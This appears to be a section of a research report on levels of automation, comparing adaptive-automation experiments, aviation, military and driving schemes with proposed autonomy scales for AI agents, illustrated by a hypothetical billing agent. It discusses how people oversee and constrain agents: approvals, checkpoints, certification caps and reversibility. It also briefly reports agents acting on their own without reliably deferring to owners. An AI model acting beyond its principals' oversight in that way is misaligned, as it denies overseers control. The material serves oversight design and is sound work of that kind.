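Perry and colleagues report that, in an experiment by Kaber and Endsley (2004), people had better situation awareness when the changing automation helped with decisions than when it helped with monitoring and carrying out actions. Johnson (2025) summarises the experiment's overall result as favourable to intermediate and adaptive automation, compared with fully manual or fully automatic work. Across the experiments, the choice of function affected situation awareness, but the best function to automate varied.

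### Helping with the function that is under strain

One explanation for such disagreements is that no stage is best in general, and help works when it eases whichever task is currently hard. In an experiment published in 2013, 60 undergraduates drove a simulated robot vehicle through a town while looking for armed people and watching a map for changes. The map task alternated between hard and easy. The help available to 31 students was a sound that played whenever the map changed. The other 29 could get automatic driving, although driving was never the difficult part.

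Students with the sound correctly identified 55% of the map changes, compared with 42% for students with automatic driving. When the help was intermittent rather than constant, heart measurements indicated less workload for students with the sound and more for students with automatic driving. These results are a problem for a rule that raises an agent's autonomy level whenever its overseer is busy. If the engineer is struggling with invoices, letting the agent release code alone raises its level but leaves her with just as many invoices.

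The same experiment shows how a slow trigger can hurt performance. Both groups did worse on the map when the help came and went than when it stayed on. With the sound, their score fell from about 60% to 50%. Part of the reason is that the help was off half the time, but the researchers also delayed each change by three minutes to imitate a system that needs time to detect strain. As a result, the help was off during hard work or on during easy work for 12 minutes of a 24-minute run. However, students spotted slightly more armed people when the help came and went (75% instead of 71%).

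### Who should decide when a function moves

Deciding when to automate a task is itself work, even if leaving that decision to the human seems to solve the problem of detecting strain. *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, by Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, reports two experiments in which a tracking task switched between manual and automatic. In the first, the system switched the task based on how engaged each person was, as measured by electrodes on the scalp. In the second, people pressed a key whenever they wanted ten seconds of automation. Each experiment also had a control group, in which each person received the switches that someone else's brain signals or key presses had triggered.

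| What caused the switches | Workload rating, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The person's own brain signals | 58.6 |
| Somebody else's brain signals | 63.3 |
| The person's own key presses | 73.5 |
| Somebody else's key presses | 60.5 |

Bailey and colleagues stress that workload was 20% lower with the brain signals than with the key. In their table, however, people who had no control over the switches reported almost as little workload as those whose brain signals triggered them, so the difference seems to come more from the key adding workload than from the brain signals reducing it. People with the key also managed fuel worse than their control group. The brain signals did not significantly improve performance, but they did improve situation awareness among people whose questionnaire answers showed a complacent attitude to automation.

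Each press of the key automated tracking for only ten seconds, so anyone who wanted a minute of automation had to keep pressing it. Most people rarely used the key and left tracking automatic only about 7% of the time. Having each press last longer might be less of a burden.

A computer can also detect the need for a change and leave the decision to the person. Clamann (2003), in *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, tested this with 40 people in a similar air traffic control task. The computer suggested changes in one trial and imposed them in another. People did better during automated periods when the computer had only suggested the change. Clamann had expected suggestions to distract people when the computer was helping with analysis or decisions, but found no evidence of that.

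Newer evidence from professionals supports the same conclusion. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a US Army report from November 2025, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested 24 army aviators on simulated flight tasks. The automation responded to a model of the aviators' workload, and its handoffs were either voluntary or forced. With voluntary handoffs, the aviators understood the situation much better across the changes and relied on the automation more appropriately.

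These findings are compatible with Bailey's if operators are burdened by having to notice that they need help but benefit from being able to refuse it. *Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation* describes a scheme in which the system reallocates functions by default, and operators can override it when they want to and have time. The scheme improved performance in tests with a simulated robotic arm.

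The case for consent is strongest when an overloaded person is being offered help, and weaker when a complacent person needs to do more. An engineer who has stopped reading test results because they are always fine may well decline a suggestion to check the next fix by hand, expecting it to be fine too. In the 1996 experiment, the people who took over the engine task had no choice. A company could reasonably let its engineer refuse help from the agent but require her to take her turns at verification.

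### The cost of switching

Researchers have long worried about the changeover itself. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1991) made it the subject of a report for the US Navy, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*. One problem is that people need time to go back to an old way of working. Perry and colleagues suggest this is why people landed fewer aircraft by hand after using the decision aid. They had grown used to a computer pointing out conflicts and then had to find the conflicts themselves.

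Another problem arises when people don't know who currently has a function. In the 2002 experiment, help came and went unannounced, and Kaber and colleagues point out that an operator may see such automation as unreliable. A display can show what the automation is doing and why, but in the army experiment such displays increased the aviators' workload, and the aviators understood the situation better without them. The worst combination was a full display with forced handoffs. Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding this information by default and showing it on demand or at particular phases of a flight.

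That advice may not apply to a simpler display. The army's version explained the reasons for a change as well as the current state, whereas a label reading "you are verifying this fix" would take a second to read. An engineer returning from lunch also may not know who has the task, while an aviator who has just agreed to a handoff does.

For the billing company, the danger is a function that nobody holds. Suppose verification passes to the engineer every Friday and the agent skips its own tests that day. If she is on holiday, the fix goes out untested, even though the profile lists a human verifier. A sensible precaution is to leave a function with its old holder until the new one accepts it, and to record who verified each release.

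### Giving verification back to the engineer

The 1996 result would be the easiest for a company to copy. Under the sign-off set-up, (2,1,2,1), the agent plans and verifies alone. On every tenth run, the company could change the profile to (2,1,0,1), so that the engineer verifies the fix before she sees the agent's tests.

The direct benefit would be small. With the invented figures from earlier, 30 errors go uncaught in 1,000 runs if the agent verifies every run. If the engineer verifies 100 of the runs, the agent misses 27 errors in the other 900 and she misses one in hers, so her 100 checks reduce the total from 30 to 28.

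The arrangement becomes worthwhile if the practice also makes her better at approving the other 900 runs, just as manual control made people better at monitoring the engine. If she then stopped a third of the 27 errors the agent had missed, the total would fall to 19. The company could test this by planting faults in the fixes she only approves and comparing how many she catches before and after her turns at verification.

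Several differences from the laboratory make this uncertain. The people in the simulator could take over the engine task at once because everything they needed was on the screen, but the engineer may need an hour to understand a fix she hasn't seen before. She also wouldn't be repeating one simple task, and checking an error in tax rates may not prepare her for an error in the choice of customers.

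Agents are also fast. Kaber's system took up to a minute to move a function, which was acceptable with aircraft that took at least a minute to cross the screen. An agent that sends ten letters a second would write to 2,000 customers in under four minutes, so a trigger that reacts to trouble during the mailing would probably come too late. But unlike a pilot, the billing company can often pause the work while a function is moved. A fix or a letter can wait an hour before it goes out. Returning verification to the engineer before the agent does anything irreversible would take time, but she wouldn't have to keep up with the agent.

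How often an engineer should have a turn at manual control is an open question. The 1996 experiment followed people for about 40 minutes after their ten minutes of manual control, and the army aviators flew only four sessions each. An engineer may oversee the same agent for years, and none of these experiments shows whether the benefit of one turn would last until the following week.

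## How level schemes fared in aviation, defence and driving

Most of the experiments on dividing and moving functions lasted minutes or hours, but airlines, the US military and carmakers have used levels of automation for years. Their experience is less controlled, though it comes from people doing real work.

### Airlines that started with levels

An airliner has several automated systems for managing its flight path. The flight management system holds the route and calculates how to fly it. The flight director shows the pilots where to steer, the autopilot moves the controls, and the autothrottle sets the engine power. Some airlines arranged these systems into a hierarchy of levels and wrote policies on using them.

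The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) comes from a group of regulators, airlines, manufacturers, pilots and researchers that advised the FAA. The report found that several airlines had started with rigid definitions of automation levels. After training pilots and flying with these definitions, the airlines concluded that the hierarchy did not exist, because pilots select the systems independently and combine them in different ways. The airlines then rewrote their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suits the situation.

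Two ordinary ways of flying a plane are hard to rank on a single scale of autonomy. A pilot can steer by hand along the path the flight director works out, or choose a heading and have the autopilot hold it. In the terms used for agents, the first automates planning and the second automates tool use.

If each of the four systems could simply be on or off, there would be 16 combinations. A ladder that adds one system at a time has five levels, so it leaves out 11 of them. Only two of the 16, everything on and everything off, rank clearly against all the others. (Real systems have many modes, and an aircraft may rule out some combinations, so the number is only illustrative.)

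The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), a guidance document for airlines, advises against rigidly defining combinations of automated systems as levels, except for the highest, with everything on, and the lowest, with everything off. It says levels may be useful for communication but are hard to apply in operation.

A ladder of levels can also lead people to respond to trouble in the wrong way. Some airlines told pilots who were confused about the automation to turn all of it off. This takes them straight to the lowest level and gives them the extra job of controlling thrust by hand. The working group thought the advice might be too simple, since in some aircraft and situations it could be better to disconnect the autopilot and leave the automatic thrust on.

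The working group studied 26 accidents, 20 major incidents and 734 incident reports, and had observers' data from 9,155 flights. But its finding on airline policies rests on interviews and other references. The group doesn't say how many airlines dropped levels, or compare their safety with that of airlines that kept them. Its account is good evidence that experienced operators found levels awkward, but not that flying became safer without them.

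Aviation still uses the word "level". An Airbus briefing note tells pilots to "use the correct level of automation for the task", and the FAA's 2022 guidance mentions "combinations/levels" in its chapter on monitoring. People can use the word loosely, to mean how much automation they have switched on, without believing in a strict scale.

### From levels to duties

Advisers to the FAA also objected to policies that dealt only with automation. ACT ARC, a committee on airline training, warned in *Recommendation 16-10*, adopted in 2016, that such policies can shift responsibility for the flight path onto the machine. Some airlines had given crews detailed guidance on when to use each system, while others had only listed levels and let crews choose.

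The committee wanted policies to start with the flight path and treat automated systems as tools for managing it. Every pilot should know the aircraft's actual and intended path and be able to fly it by hand. The FAA adopted this approach in 2022 and defines flight path management as planning, execution and assurance. These correspond roughly to planning, tool use and verification in an agent's work.

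The FAA's guidance also assigns duties to each pilot. One flies, and remains in control of the path even when the autopilot is on. The other monitors the flight, comparing the actual path with the expected one, calling out deviations, and intervening if the first pilot doesn't correct them. To swap roles, the pilots hand over and accept control aloud, with a short briefing on the state of the aircraft. The billing company could use the same handover rule when it passes verification from the agent to the engineer.

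Other duties can interfere with monitoring. One airline required an announcement to passengers as the aircraft passed through 10,000 feet, just when new altitude clearances and radio frequencies were likely. The announcement took one pilot's attention away, so the airline dropped the rule.

But assigning verification to someone doesn't ensure that they do it. The working group found that pilots commonly skipped some of the required checks on entries in the flight management system. Observers could rate a crew highly just for doing all the checks. Because the data are usually right, skipping a check usually has no consequences, and pilots learn that checking rarely finds anything. Occasionally, though, a skipped check would have caught an error. The group's examples of data-entry errors include an Emirates Airbus that struck its tail at Melbourne in 2009.

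Function profiles have this problem as much as levels do. The billing engineer may be the named verifier and still stop checking after forty correct fixes. One airline tried to keep its pilots involved by having them fly precision approaches by hand, using a head-up display, instead of letting the aircraft land itself. It reported that they were better prepared to fly a complicated go-around if the landing had to be abandoned. That is only the airline's impression, but it fits the experiments in which a period of manual control improved monitoring.

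### A category for each task

The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) goes further and holds that specific tasks are automated, not the aircraft. It covers everything from small drones to airliners, and sorts each automated task into one of four categories:

| Category | Can the automation do the task? | Must the pilot monitor it? | Can the pilot do the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
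| Assistive | No, it only helps | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative | Yes, though perhaps not in all conditions | No | Yes |
| Autonomous | Yes | No | No |

These categories form a short scale, but the FAA applies it to one task at a time. One aircraft could have supervised navigation and autonomous fuel management. A task's category helps determine how reliable the system must be and what the pilot must be qualified to do.

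The last column makes a distinction that the billing agent's profiles lack. In those profiles, "Agent alone" could mean that the engineer must watch the agent release a fix, that she needn't watch but could release one herself, or that she has no way to release one. In the third case she cannot take over, so the agent has to handle every situation correctly. A company should know which of these it has chosen before it decides how many engineers to keep.

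The FAA also warns that the combined complexity of all the automated tasks can become a significant risk, because the pilot has to predict how the whole aircraft will behave. So choosing a sensible category for each task is not enough. The FAA offers the framework as an initial step for discussion, and it is too new to have an operating record. Levels also remain in aviation, since the FAA cites several organisations that have proposed them, including the European regulator.

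### The Pentagon's advisers reject levels

The US military used levels mainly to plan and develop uncrewed vehicles. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice, reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of levels. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), called them "counter-productive" for several reasons.

One problem with assigning a single level was that a mission involves many functions at the same time. A drone might hold its course without help while a human chooses what to look at and software sorts the images. Some functions need a person's involvement and others don't, so the system is at more than one level. The division of work also changes during a mission, since an aircraft that takes off by itself may need close direction once it reaches its target.

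Another reason was that the services had turned levels into development milestones. The task force traced this to a misreading of Sheridan's early work, which described how a person and a computer were sharing a task at a given moment, not stages through which a vehicle should progress. A programme that has to reach level 6 has a reason to fund the functions that count towards that level and neglect the display that would show operators what the vehicle is doing. The task force said this focus on the machine had led to brittle designs that needed extra people to make them work.

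The first two reasons are objections to giving a whole vehicle one level for a whole mission, and rating each function separately in each phase would address them. The third is about the misuse of levels. A profile could be misused in the same way if managers began to treat every move from "human" to "agent alone" as progress.

The task force rejected autonomy levels but thought the military was using too little autonomy. It thought talk of levels encouraged commanders' fears of machines acting without limits. It wanted more automation for particular tasks. For example, it thought Predator drones could cost less to operate if the aircraft, rather than people, handled take-off and landing.

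### The three-part replacement

The task force proposed that designers look at every system in three ways:

| View | What the designer considers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive echelon | Whose work the automation supports, from the operator of one vehicle to the mission commander | Software points a camera for the operator and suggests plans to the team leader |
| Mission timeline | How the division of work changes from start to finish | The aircraft takes off alone, and people redirect it when the target moves |
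| Trade-offs | What may get worse when automation improves something else | More video gives a wider view but takes more people to analyse |

The five trade-offs are between the best performance in expected conditions and resilience in unexpected ones, between efficiency and thoroughness, between central and distributed control, between local and global views, and between short-term and long-term goals.

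The Predator illustrates the fourth. According to the task force, the extra data the aircraft collected led to a 30% increase in the number of analysts, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot. An autonomy level for the aircraft would not show this bottleneck, which was among the people on the ground. The billing company could have a similar problem if its agent produced fixes faster than its engineer could read them.

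The framework is more useful for raising questions than for answering them. It has no rule for choosing between efficiency and thoroughness, and the task force acknowledged that designers still needed a formal measure of brittleness. The task force called the framework a "candidate" for the Pentagon to refine. It also did not avoid rankings entirely, since its chapter on military benefits describes space systems by degrees of autonomy, from limited to full.

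The task force's two chairs, Murphy and Shields (2012), were blunter in their slides, *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems*, which recommended that the Pentagon "abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy". Two later briefings from the Pentagon's autonomy research group, both titled *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015; Schuette, 2017), repeated the task force's call to embrace the three-part framework. The record shows that the framework influenced research managers, but not that the department formally adopted it or required programmes to use it.

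A Pentagon directive from November 2012, revised in 2023, sorts weapons into categories of autonomy based on a single function, target selection. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, while an autonomous one can select and engage targets by itself. These categories help determine which weapons need extra review by senior officials.

### Six levels of driving automation

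Levels have done best in the car industry. SAE International, an engineering standards organisation, published its levels of driving automation in 2014 and has revised them several times. The FAA's 2025 framework cites the edition of April 2021. The levels depend on who steers and controls the speed, who watches the road and responds to it, and who takes over when the automation cannot continue:

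| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Where the automation works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3 | System | System | A user who must be ready to take over | Limited conditions |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
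| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a person could drive |

Each level is a fixed set of functions. Each higher level gives the system more to do and returns nothing to the driver, so the levels are strictly ordered and a level works as a short name for a profile. A level applies to the feature in use rather than permanently to the car, so the same car can be at level 2 on a motorway and level 0 in a side street. This avoids one of the mistakes that the Defense Science Board criticised.

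SAE has mostly practical reasons for using levels. It wants to clarify the driver's role, help lawmakers define the scope of their rules, and give engineers, lawyers and journalists a common shorthand. It also tries to stay close to earlier schemes, because changing familiar terms has drawbacks. SAE states that a higher level does not mean a system is better, is more sophisticated or should reach the market later.

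Critics doubt that people read the numbers that way. In *It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020), Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe argue that the levels focus on what the vehicle can do, make progress look like a climb towards full autonomy, and draw attention away from the roads, rules and people that an automated vehicle depends on. SAE's disclaimer doesn't fully answer this criticism, because numbering the levels from 0 to 5 encourages people to rank them.

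In 2019, Toshiyuki Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan, a co-author of the ten-level scale, made a more technical criticism, of level 3 rather than levels in general. At level 3, the driver may stop watching the road but must respond to a prompt from the car. The definition relies on an appropriate response from a person who may not know what is happening, and Inagaki and Sheridan analysed ways to improve it.

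The level alone doesn't determine what the car does if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over. For the systems it covers, a separate United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires the car to carry out a manoeuvre that minimises the risk, such as slowing to a stop. So even where the level defines the bundle exactly, designers and regulators need a further rule about the link between the system and its fallback.

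Jamieson and Skraaning, whose nuclear simulator study challenged the lumberjack effect, object that the SAE taxonomy excludes features that intervene only briefly, such as emergency braking, even though these also control the car's motion. A car that brakes by itself to avoid a pedestrian can therefore count as level 0 if its driver does everything else. They see the taxonomy as a simplified agreement between interested parties and question how well it can guide design or regulation. Kaber had cited the taxonomy's adoption as evidence that levels are useful.

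Regulators have used the levels mostly to separate systems that need a human to watch the road from those that don't. California's 2018 rules on autonomous vehicles applied to levels 3, 4 and 5. In 2021, when the US road safety regulator ordered companies to report crashes, it treated level 2 systems separately from those at levels 3 to 5. Neither regulator needed to distinguish between all six levels.

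The chip and software company Mobileye proposed a rival vocabulary in 2023 that makes this explicit. It describes systems by whether the driver must keep eyes on the road or hands on the wheel, and whether there has to be a driver at all. A buyer can understand "hands off, eyes on" without looking up a number. Engineers need more detail, including the conditions in which the system works and what it does when those conditions no longer hold.

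### Who answers for a self-driving car in Britain

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 defines autonomous travel in its own words instead of using SAE's numbered levels. A vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel this way safely and legally.

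The Act then assigns duties to different parties. An authorised self-driving entity, which could be the manufacturer or the software developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. Some features require a "user-in-charge", a person who is in the vehicle and able to drive it but isn't driving. This person is generally immune from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives, but keeps other duties, such as insuring it. If the vehicle signals the person to take over, the immunity ends after a set period. On journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the vehicle.

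This is close to the "who answers for it" column in the billing agent's profile. An SAE level identifies who or what takes over if the automation fails, but not who is liable, and SAE describes its levels as technical, not legal. At level 3, for example, British law has to specify when responsibility passes back to the human, which may be some seconds after the car signals for a takeover.

Under the Act, a vehicle isn't self-driving if a person has to keep watching, and the driver remains responsible in the ordinary way. That makes the legal position clear for level 2 systems, but it doesn't make drivers watch. In the pooled studies, drivers looked away more when they used these systems.

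The Act received royal assent in May 2024 but depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government said it would allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and planned to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027. Parliament has shown that it can write duties into law without using levels, but British courts have had little chance to test the Act.

### How much these cases prove

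Level schemes have worked well where people needed a shared word or a threshold, and badly where pilots or designers had to work from them in detail. This pattern is plausible and fits the theory, since a threshold needs only one clear boundary while a cockpit needs many combinations. But the cases look like stronger evidence side by side than they are.

The aviation working group and the Defense Science Board task force were not fully independent. David Woods was a member of both, and he and Sidney Dekker had already argued against dividing work by lists of functions. One member of a large panel can't dictate its findings, and the airlines reported their own experience, but the two bodies' agreement is less striking than if they had reached it separately.

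The cases also come from people who had a reason to report something. An airline that had rewritten its policy had more to explain to the working group than one that was content with its levels. Among carmakers the bias may favour levels, since wide use of the SAE levels shows that companies and officials find them convenient but doesn't show that drivers understand them. None of the three fields has a comparison group, so nobody can tell whether the same airlines or drone programmes would have done better with a different scheme from the start.

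Jamieson and Skraaning add a case from oil drilling that shows how thin such evidence can be. At a workshop in 2014, Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the oil services company Schlumberger, described how an industry group had considered levels of automation over five or six meetings. He asked whether anybody in the room found the idea useful, and nobody said yes. Chapman said the group found levels too abstract to be "fit for purpose" in designing drilling automation.

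One room's silence is weak evidence of what an industry thinks, and the same industry has since found a use for levels. ExxonMobil now rates the agents that repair its drilling data on a five-level scale of permitted autonomy. The two verdicts are compatible because Chapman's group wanted help designing machinery, while ExxonMobil wanted a rule for which actions need a supervisor's approval.

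## Level schemes and function profiles proposed for AI agents

Since 2025, researchers and companies have proposed at least five scales of autonomy levels for AI agents, along with schemes that split autonomy or authority into several parts. ExxonMobil has applied its scale to working systems, but most of the others have no operating record. One practical way to compare them is by what the billing company's engineer could learn from each about her job.

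### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues define each level by what the user does. Applied to the double charge, their levels look like this:

| Level | User's role | What the billing agent does | What the engineer can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests code and summarises logs while she works on the fault | Everything, because she runs the job |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then does the parts she gives it | She can edit the plan and take over any part |
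| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the job, asking for her views along the way | She can pause it and request changes, but may be unable to edit its work or take over |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it gets stuck or needs her consent | She can choose beforehand which actions need consent |
| 5 | Observer | Does the whole job | Nothing, apart from using an emergency off-switch |

Between levels 2 and 3, the agent starts to lead the planning, and the engineer may lose the ability to edit its patch or take over. A company could let the agent lead the planning and still let the engineer open the code and change a line, which would combine level 3 planning with level 2 control. Between levels 3 and 4, the engineer stops commenting on the plan, which the agent now shows her only for information. In the earlier invented figures, 20 of every 50 errors were mistakes in the plan, so interrupting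 her less would also remove a good opportunity to catch them.

The sign-off set-up fits level 4 well. Plan-and-check is harder to place, because the engineer plans like a level 1 operator while the agent releases code and sends letters as freely as at level 5. Level 2 is probably the closest, since she and the agent divide the work, but level 2 suggests frequent contact and an easy takeover, and she has neither. None of the five levels specifies who verifies the result.

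Feng and colleagues still have a reasonable case for a single scale. They want a label that other developers, auditors and even other agents can read. For testing and combining agents, a rough label of this kind may be more useful than an exact profile that only its authors can interpret. Testers might concentrate on long-term planning for agents at levels 4 and 5, and on whether agents at levels 2 and 3 ask at the right time. The label also helps people choose which agents to combine, since a team of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while level 5 agents might communicate so little that people found them hard to steer or debug.

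### Certificates that cap an agent's level

Feng and colleagues suggest certifying agents by level. A developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The body would run its own tests and, if satisfied, certify the agent's maximum level for its particular model, prompts, tools and environment. If the billing company gave a certified agent a new tool for editing the customer database, the company would need to renew the certificate.

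A cap at level 4 would rule out an agent that does the whole job without consulting anyone. It would not specify whether the engineer has to approve letters, releases or both, because the user chooses which actions need consent. The protection also depends on the engineer. Feng and colleagues give an example in which a level 5 agent can earn money by itself, while a level 4 agent needs one simple approval to do the same. They conclude that the two carry similar risks.

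To find an agent's level, they propose an "assisted evaluation". Testers first run the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen pass mark, it is at level 5. If not, the testers allow approvals, then advice, and so on until it passes. A hypothetical billing agent might fix 70% of test faults alone, 85% with approvals and 92% with advice. It would be at level 3 with a pass mark of 90%, but at level 4 with one of 80%.

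This fits awkwardly with their claim that developers choose an agent's autonomy independently of its capability. An agent may need a person either because its developers made it wait for approval or because it can't do the job, and the test would put both cases at the same level. Other researchers define autonomy as an ability. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, describe it as the capacity to operate without external guidance.

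### Lowering the level until the risk is acceptable

ExxonMobil's scheme avoids that confusion by rating capability and permission separately. Zheng and colleagues cap permission at the capability rating, so an agent capable of level 3 cannot be permitted to work at level 4. Reviewers then look for a permitted level at which the risk is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable even at level 1, where the agent acts only when a person calls on it, the company has to redesign the application.

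The billing agent is capable of level 4, but letting it work without individual approvals seems too risky for letters the company can't recall. At level 3, the agent may act if a person approves the action, if the action is reversible, or if the company has some other way to limit the damage. Sign-off meets this requirement, but plan-and-check doesn't, because the agent sends letters without approval and the company can't recall them. A delay before sending might be enough to fix this.

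This rule flags the plan-and-check set-up because of its unapproved letters, but it accepts the sign-off set-up, where the agent alone tests the fix. Ranking each set-up by the most consequential thing the agent does has the same result.

Zheng and colleagues also want the levels to outlast today's models, so they define each level by observable behaviour and decision-making authority instead of benchmark scores. Durability gives the levels an advantage over detailed profiles, which a company may have to rewrite whenever an agent gains a new ability.

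### Adding a scale for reach

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) keeps Feng and colleagues' five levels, with some changes, and adds a second scale for what the agent can access and change. At level 1, the agent works only with information that people supply. Level 2 adds safe local tools, level 3 adds read-only access, level 4 adds changes that are easy to undo, and level 5 adds changes that are hard to undo. Reading invoices is at level 3, releasing the fix at level 4 and sending letters at level 5. A single rating for the whole agent would have to be level 5, the highest of these.

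Safin and Balta point out that approval doesn't make an action reversible, and an engineer can approve two thousand letters that turn out to be wrong. The company could instead have the agent put the letters in a queue where staff can edit them before sending. This lowers the agent's reach from 5 to 4 and may make it reasonable to let the agent prepare the letters unsupervised.

Their other tactics include checkpoints, which stop the work at a fixed step however confident the agent is, and escalation, where the agent stops when it judges that it needs help. Escalation takes less of the engineer's time but relies on the agent to recognise its own limits.

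Another scale, by Mirsky, runs from 0 to 5. An agent at level 2 can carry out well-defined parts of a job alone, and one at level 3 can also recognise when a situation is beyond it and hand over to a person. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) places the agents it studied at level 2. They sent email, ran commands and managed files on their own, but could not reliably tell when to defer to their owners. A higher level on this scale can be a reason to worry less. A billing company whose agent is at level 2 should put a checkpoint before the letters go out instead of waiting for the agent to ask.

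### Describing the agent in four dimensions

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) describe agents by autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is how much an agent can affect its environment, and generality is the range of things it can do. They use the four dimensions to draw up "agentic profiles" of systems such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo and Waymo's self-driving cars. They separate the dimensions partly because the same model can have very different effects depending on its tools and surroundings.

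These profiles describe an agent, not how it divides the work with a person, as an allocation profile does. An agentic profile still ranks autonomy on a single scale from 0 to 5, adapted from the SAE driving levels. An agent at level 3 does most tasks independently but needs human input for critical decisions. Level 3 roughly matches sign-off, but it doesn't specify which decisions are critical.

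The efficacy scale is also hard to apply to the billing job. It rates an agent by how much it can change and by whether its environment is simulated, mediated or physical. In a mediated environment, the agent can affect the real world only through people, while in a physical one it handles tangible objects. The billing agent can charge thousands of customers without going through a person or handling any objects, so neither description fits. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call their ratings initial guidance and expect them to need refinement. For software agents, the most useful addition might be a category for direct changes to records and payments.

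### Four measures that become one again

*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) splits autonomy into four measures, each ranging from 0 to 1 (social autonomy can approach 1 but not reach it). The table shows invented values of these measures for two billing agents.

| Kind of autonomy | What it measures | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | How far the agent's beliefs are independent of its supervisor's | 0.7 | 0.2 |
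| Executive | How likely it is to act outside what the supervisor would approve | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Evaluative | How far its goals are from the supervisor's | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Social | How much of its communication it starts itself | 0.4 | 0.8 |

In the formal version, epistemic autonomy is 1 − I/H, where H is the uncertainty in the agent's beliefs and I is the information those beliefs share with the supervisor's. If the engineer's beliefs account for 30% of the uncertainty in Agent A's beliefs, Agent A's score is 0.7.

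Tibebu and Shemtaga then combine the four measures into a weighted sum, with positive weights that add up to 1. With equal weights, both agents score 0.5. The main analysis instead uses executive autonomy multiplied by epistemic autonomy, which is 0.56 for Agent A and 0.18 for Agent B.

They multiply the two scores because they model an agent's behaviour as a mixture of following people's wishes and following its own policy. For Agent A, 80% of the mixture is its own policy, and 70% of that part depends on beliefs the engineer doesn't share, so 56% of its behaviour is both independent and hidden from her. Agent B acts independently even more often, but she can usually predict what it will do because she knows most of what it knows. Adding the two scores would miss this interaction, much as a fixed weight for planning failed when the effect of planning depended on who verified.

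They use the product to determine when people can no longer divide responsibility fairly. In their model, people and agents can both hold shares of responsibility, the shares must add up to 1, and nobody's share may exceed their ability to foresee the outcome. If the engineer and the agent influence each other in a loop, a product of 0.56 limits each to a share of 0.44. Their shares then total at most 0.88, leaving 0.12 unassigned. In a loop of n members, some responsibility is left unassigned when the product exceeds 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two members and about 0.67 for three. Agent A is above the two-member threshold and Agent B is well below it, although their aggregates are equal.

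The proof looks doubtful where it limits how well people can predict an outcome by limiting the information they share with the agent. An engineer could be 99% sure that a routine release will succeed without knowing anything about the agent's private beliefs. The model also gives part of the responsibility to software, which no company can discipline or sue. A company could name the engineer as responsible for everything, though she might reasonably object that she couldn't have foreseen the mistake.

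The example still shows why a summary number has to fit its purpose. The product leaves out evaluative and social autonomy, so it would be a poor guide to whether the agent should write to customers.

### Levels that list rights

The scheme in *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a list of functions. Its levels show which of four rights a participant has: to carry out a task, break it into smaller tasks, start new tasks, and reorganise how the participants work together.

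| Level | Carry out | Break down | Start | Reorganise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Passive tool | No | No | No | No |
| 1. Suggestive assistant | Suggestions only | No | No | No |
| 2. Delegated executor | Yes | No | No | No |
| 3. Proactive actor | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4. Autonomous orchestrator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Plan-and-check is at level 2, because the engineer decides what to do and the agent does it. Sign-off seems to fall between levels 2 and 3, because the agent breaks down its assigned job but has no right to look for other faults to fix. Hasan and colleagues partly resolve this by describing a level 3 agent as one that starts only sub-tasks within its assigned work, but their definition of the right to start tasks includes new tasks that nobody has asked for. A company would need to decide which meaning applies, because under the broader one an agent assigned to fix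 a double charge could also rewrite the discount rules.

Hasan and colleagues assign a level to a participant in a particular task, so an agent can be at different levels in different parts of a job. In their example, agents playing a developer and a tester are at level 1 when they only make suggestions while another agent writes requirements, and at level 2 when they rank the requirements themselves. The levels could similarly serve as settings in a profile for the billing agent, with level 3 for diagnosis and level 1 for letters.

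They call the four rights a complete and non-redundant description of operational independence, but none of them covers verification. If the company moved the final check from the engineer to the agent, the rights in both set-ups could stay the same unless it listed that check as a separate task.

By this point, "level 3" has five meanings:

| Scheme | An agent at level 3 | In the billing job |
|---|---|---|
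| User roles | Leads the work and consults the user | Asks the engineer to comment on its diagnosis |
| ExxonMobil's permitted levels | Acts under supervision | Releases the fix after she approves it |
| Mirsky's scale | Knows when to hand over | Calls her when the invoices make no sense |
| Scale adapted from driving | Does most tasks but needs input on critical decisions | Asks her whether to patch or rewrite the module |
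| Rights in a software team | Breaks down work and starts tasks | Opens a new task to search for related faults |

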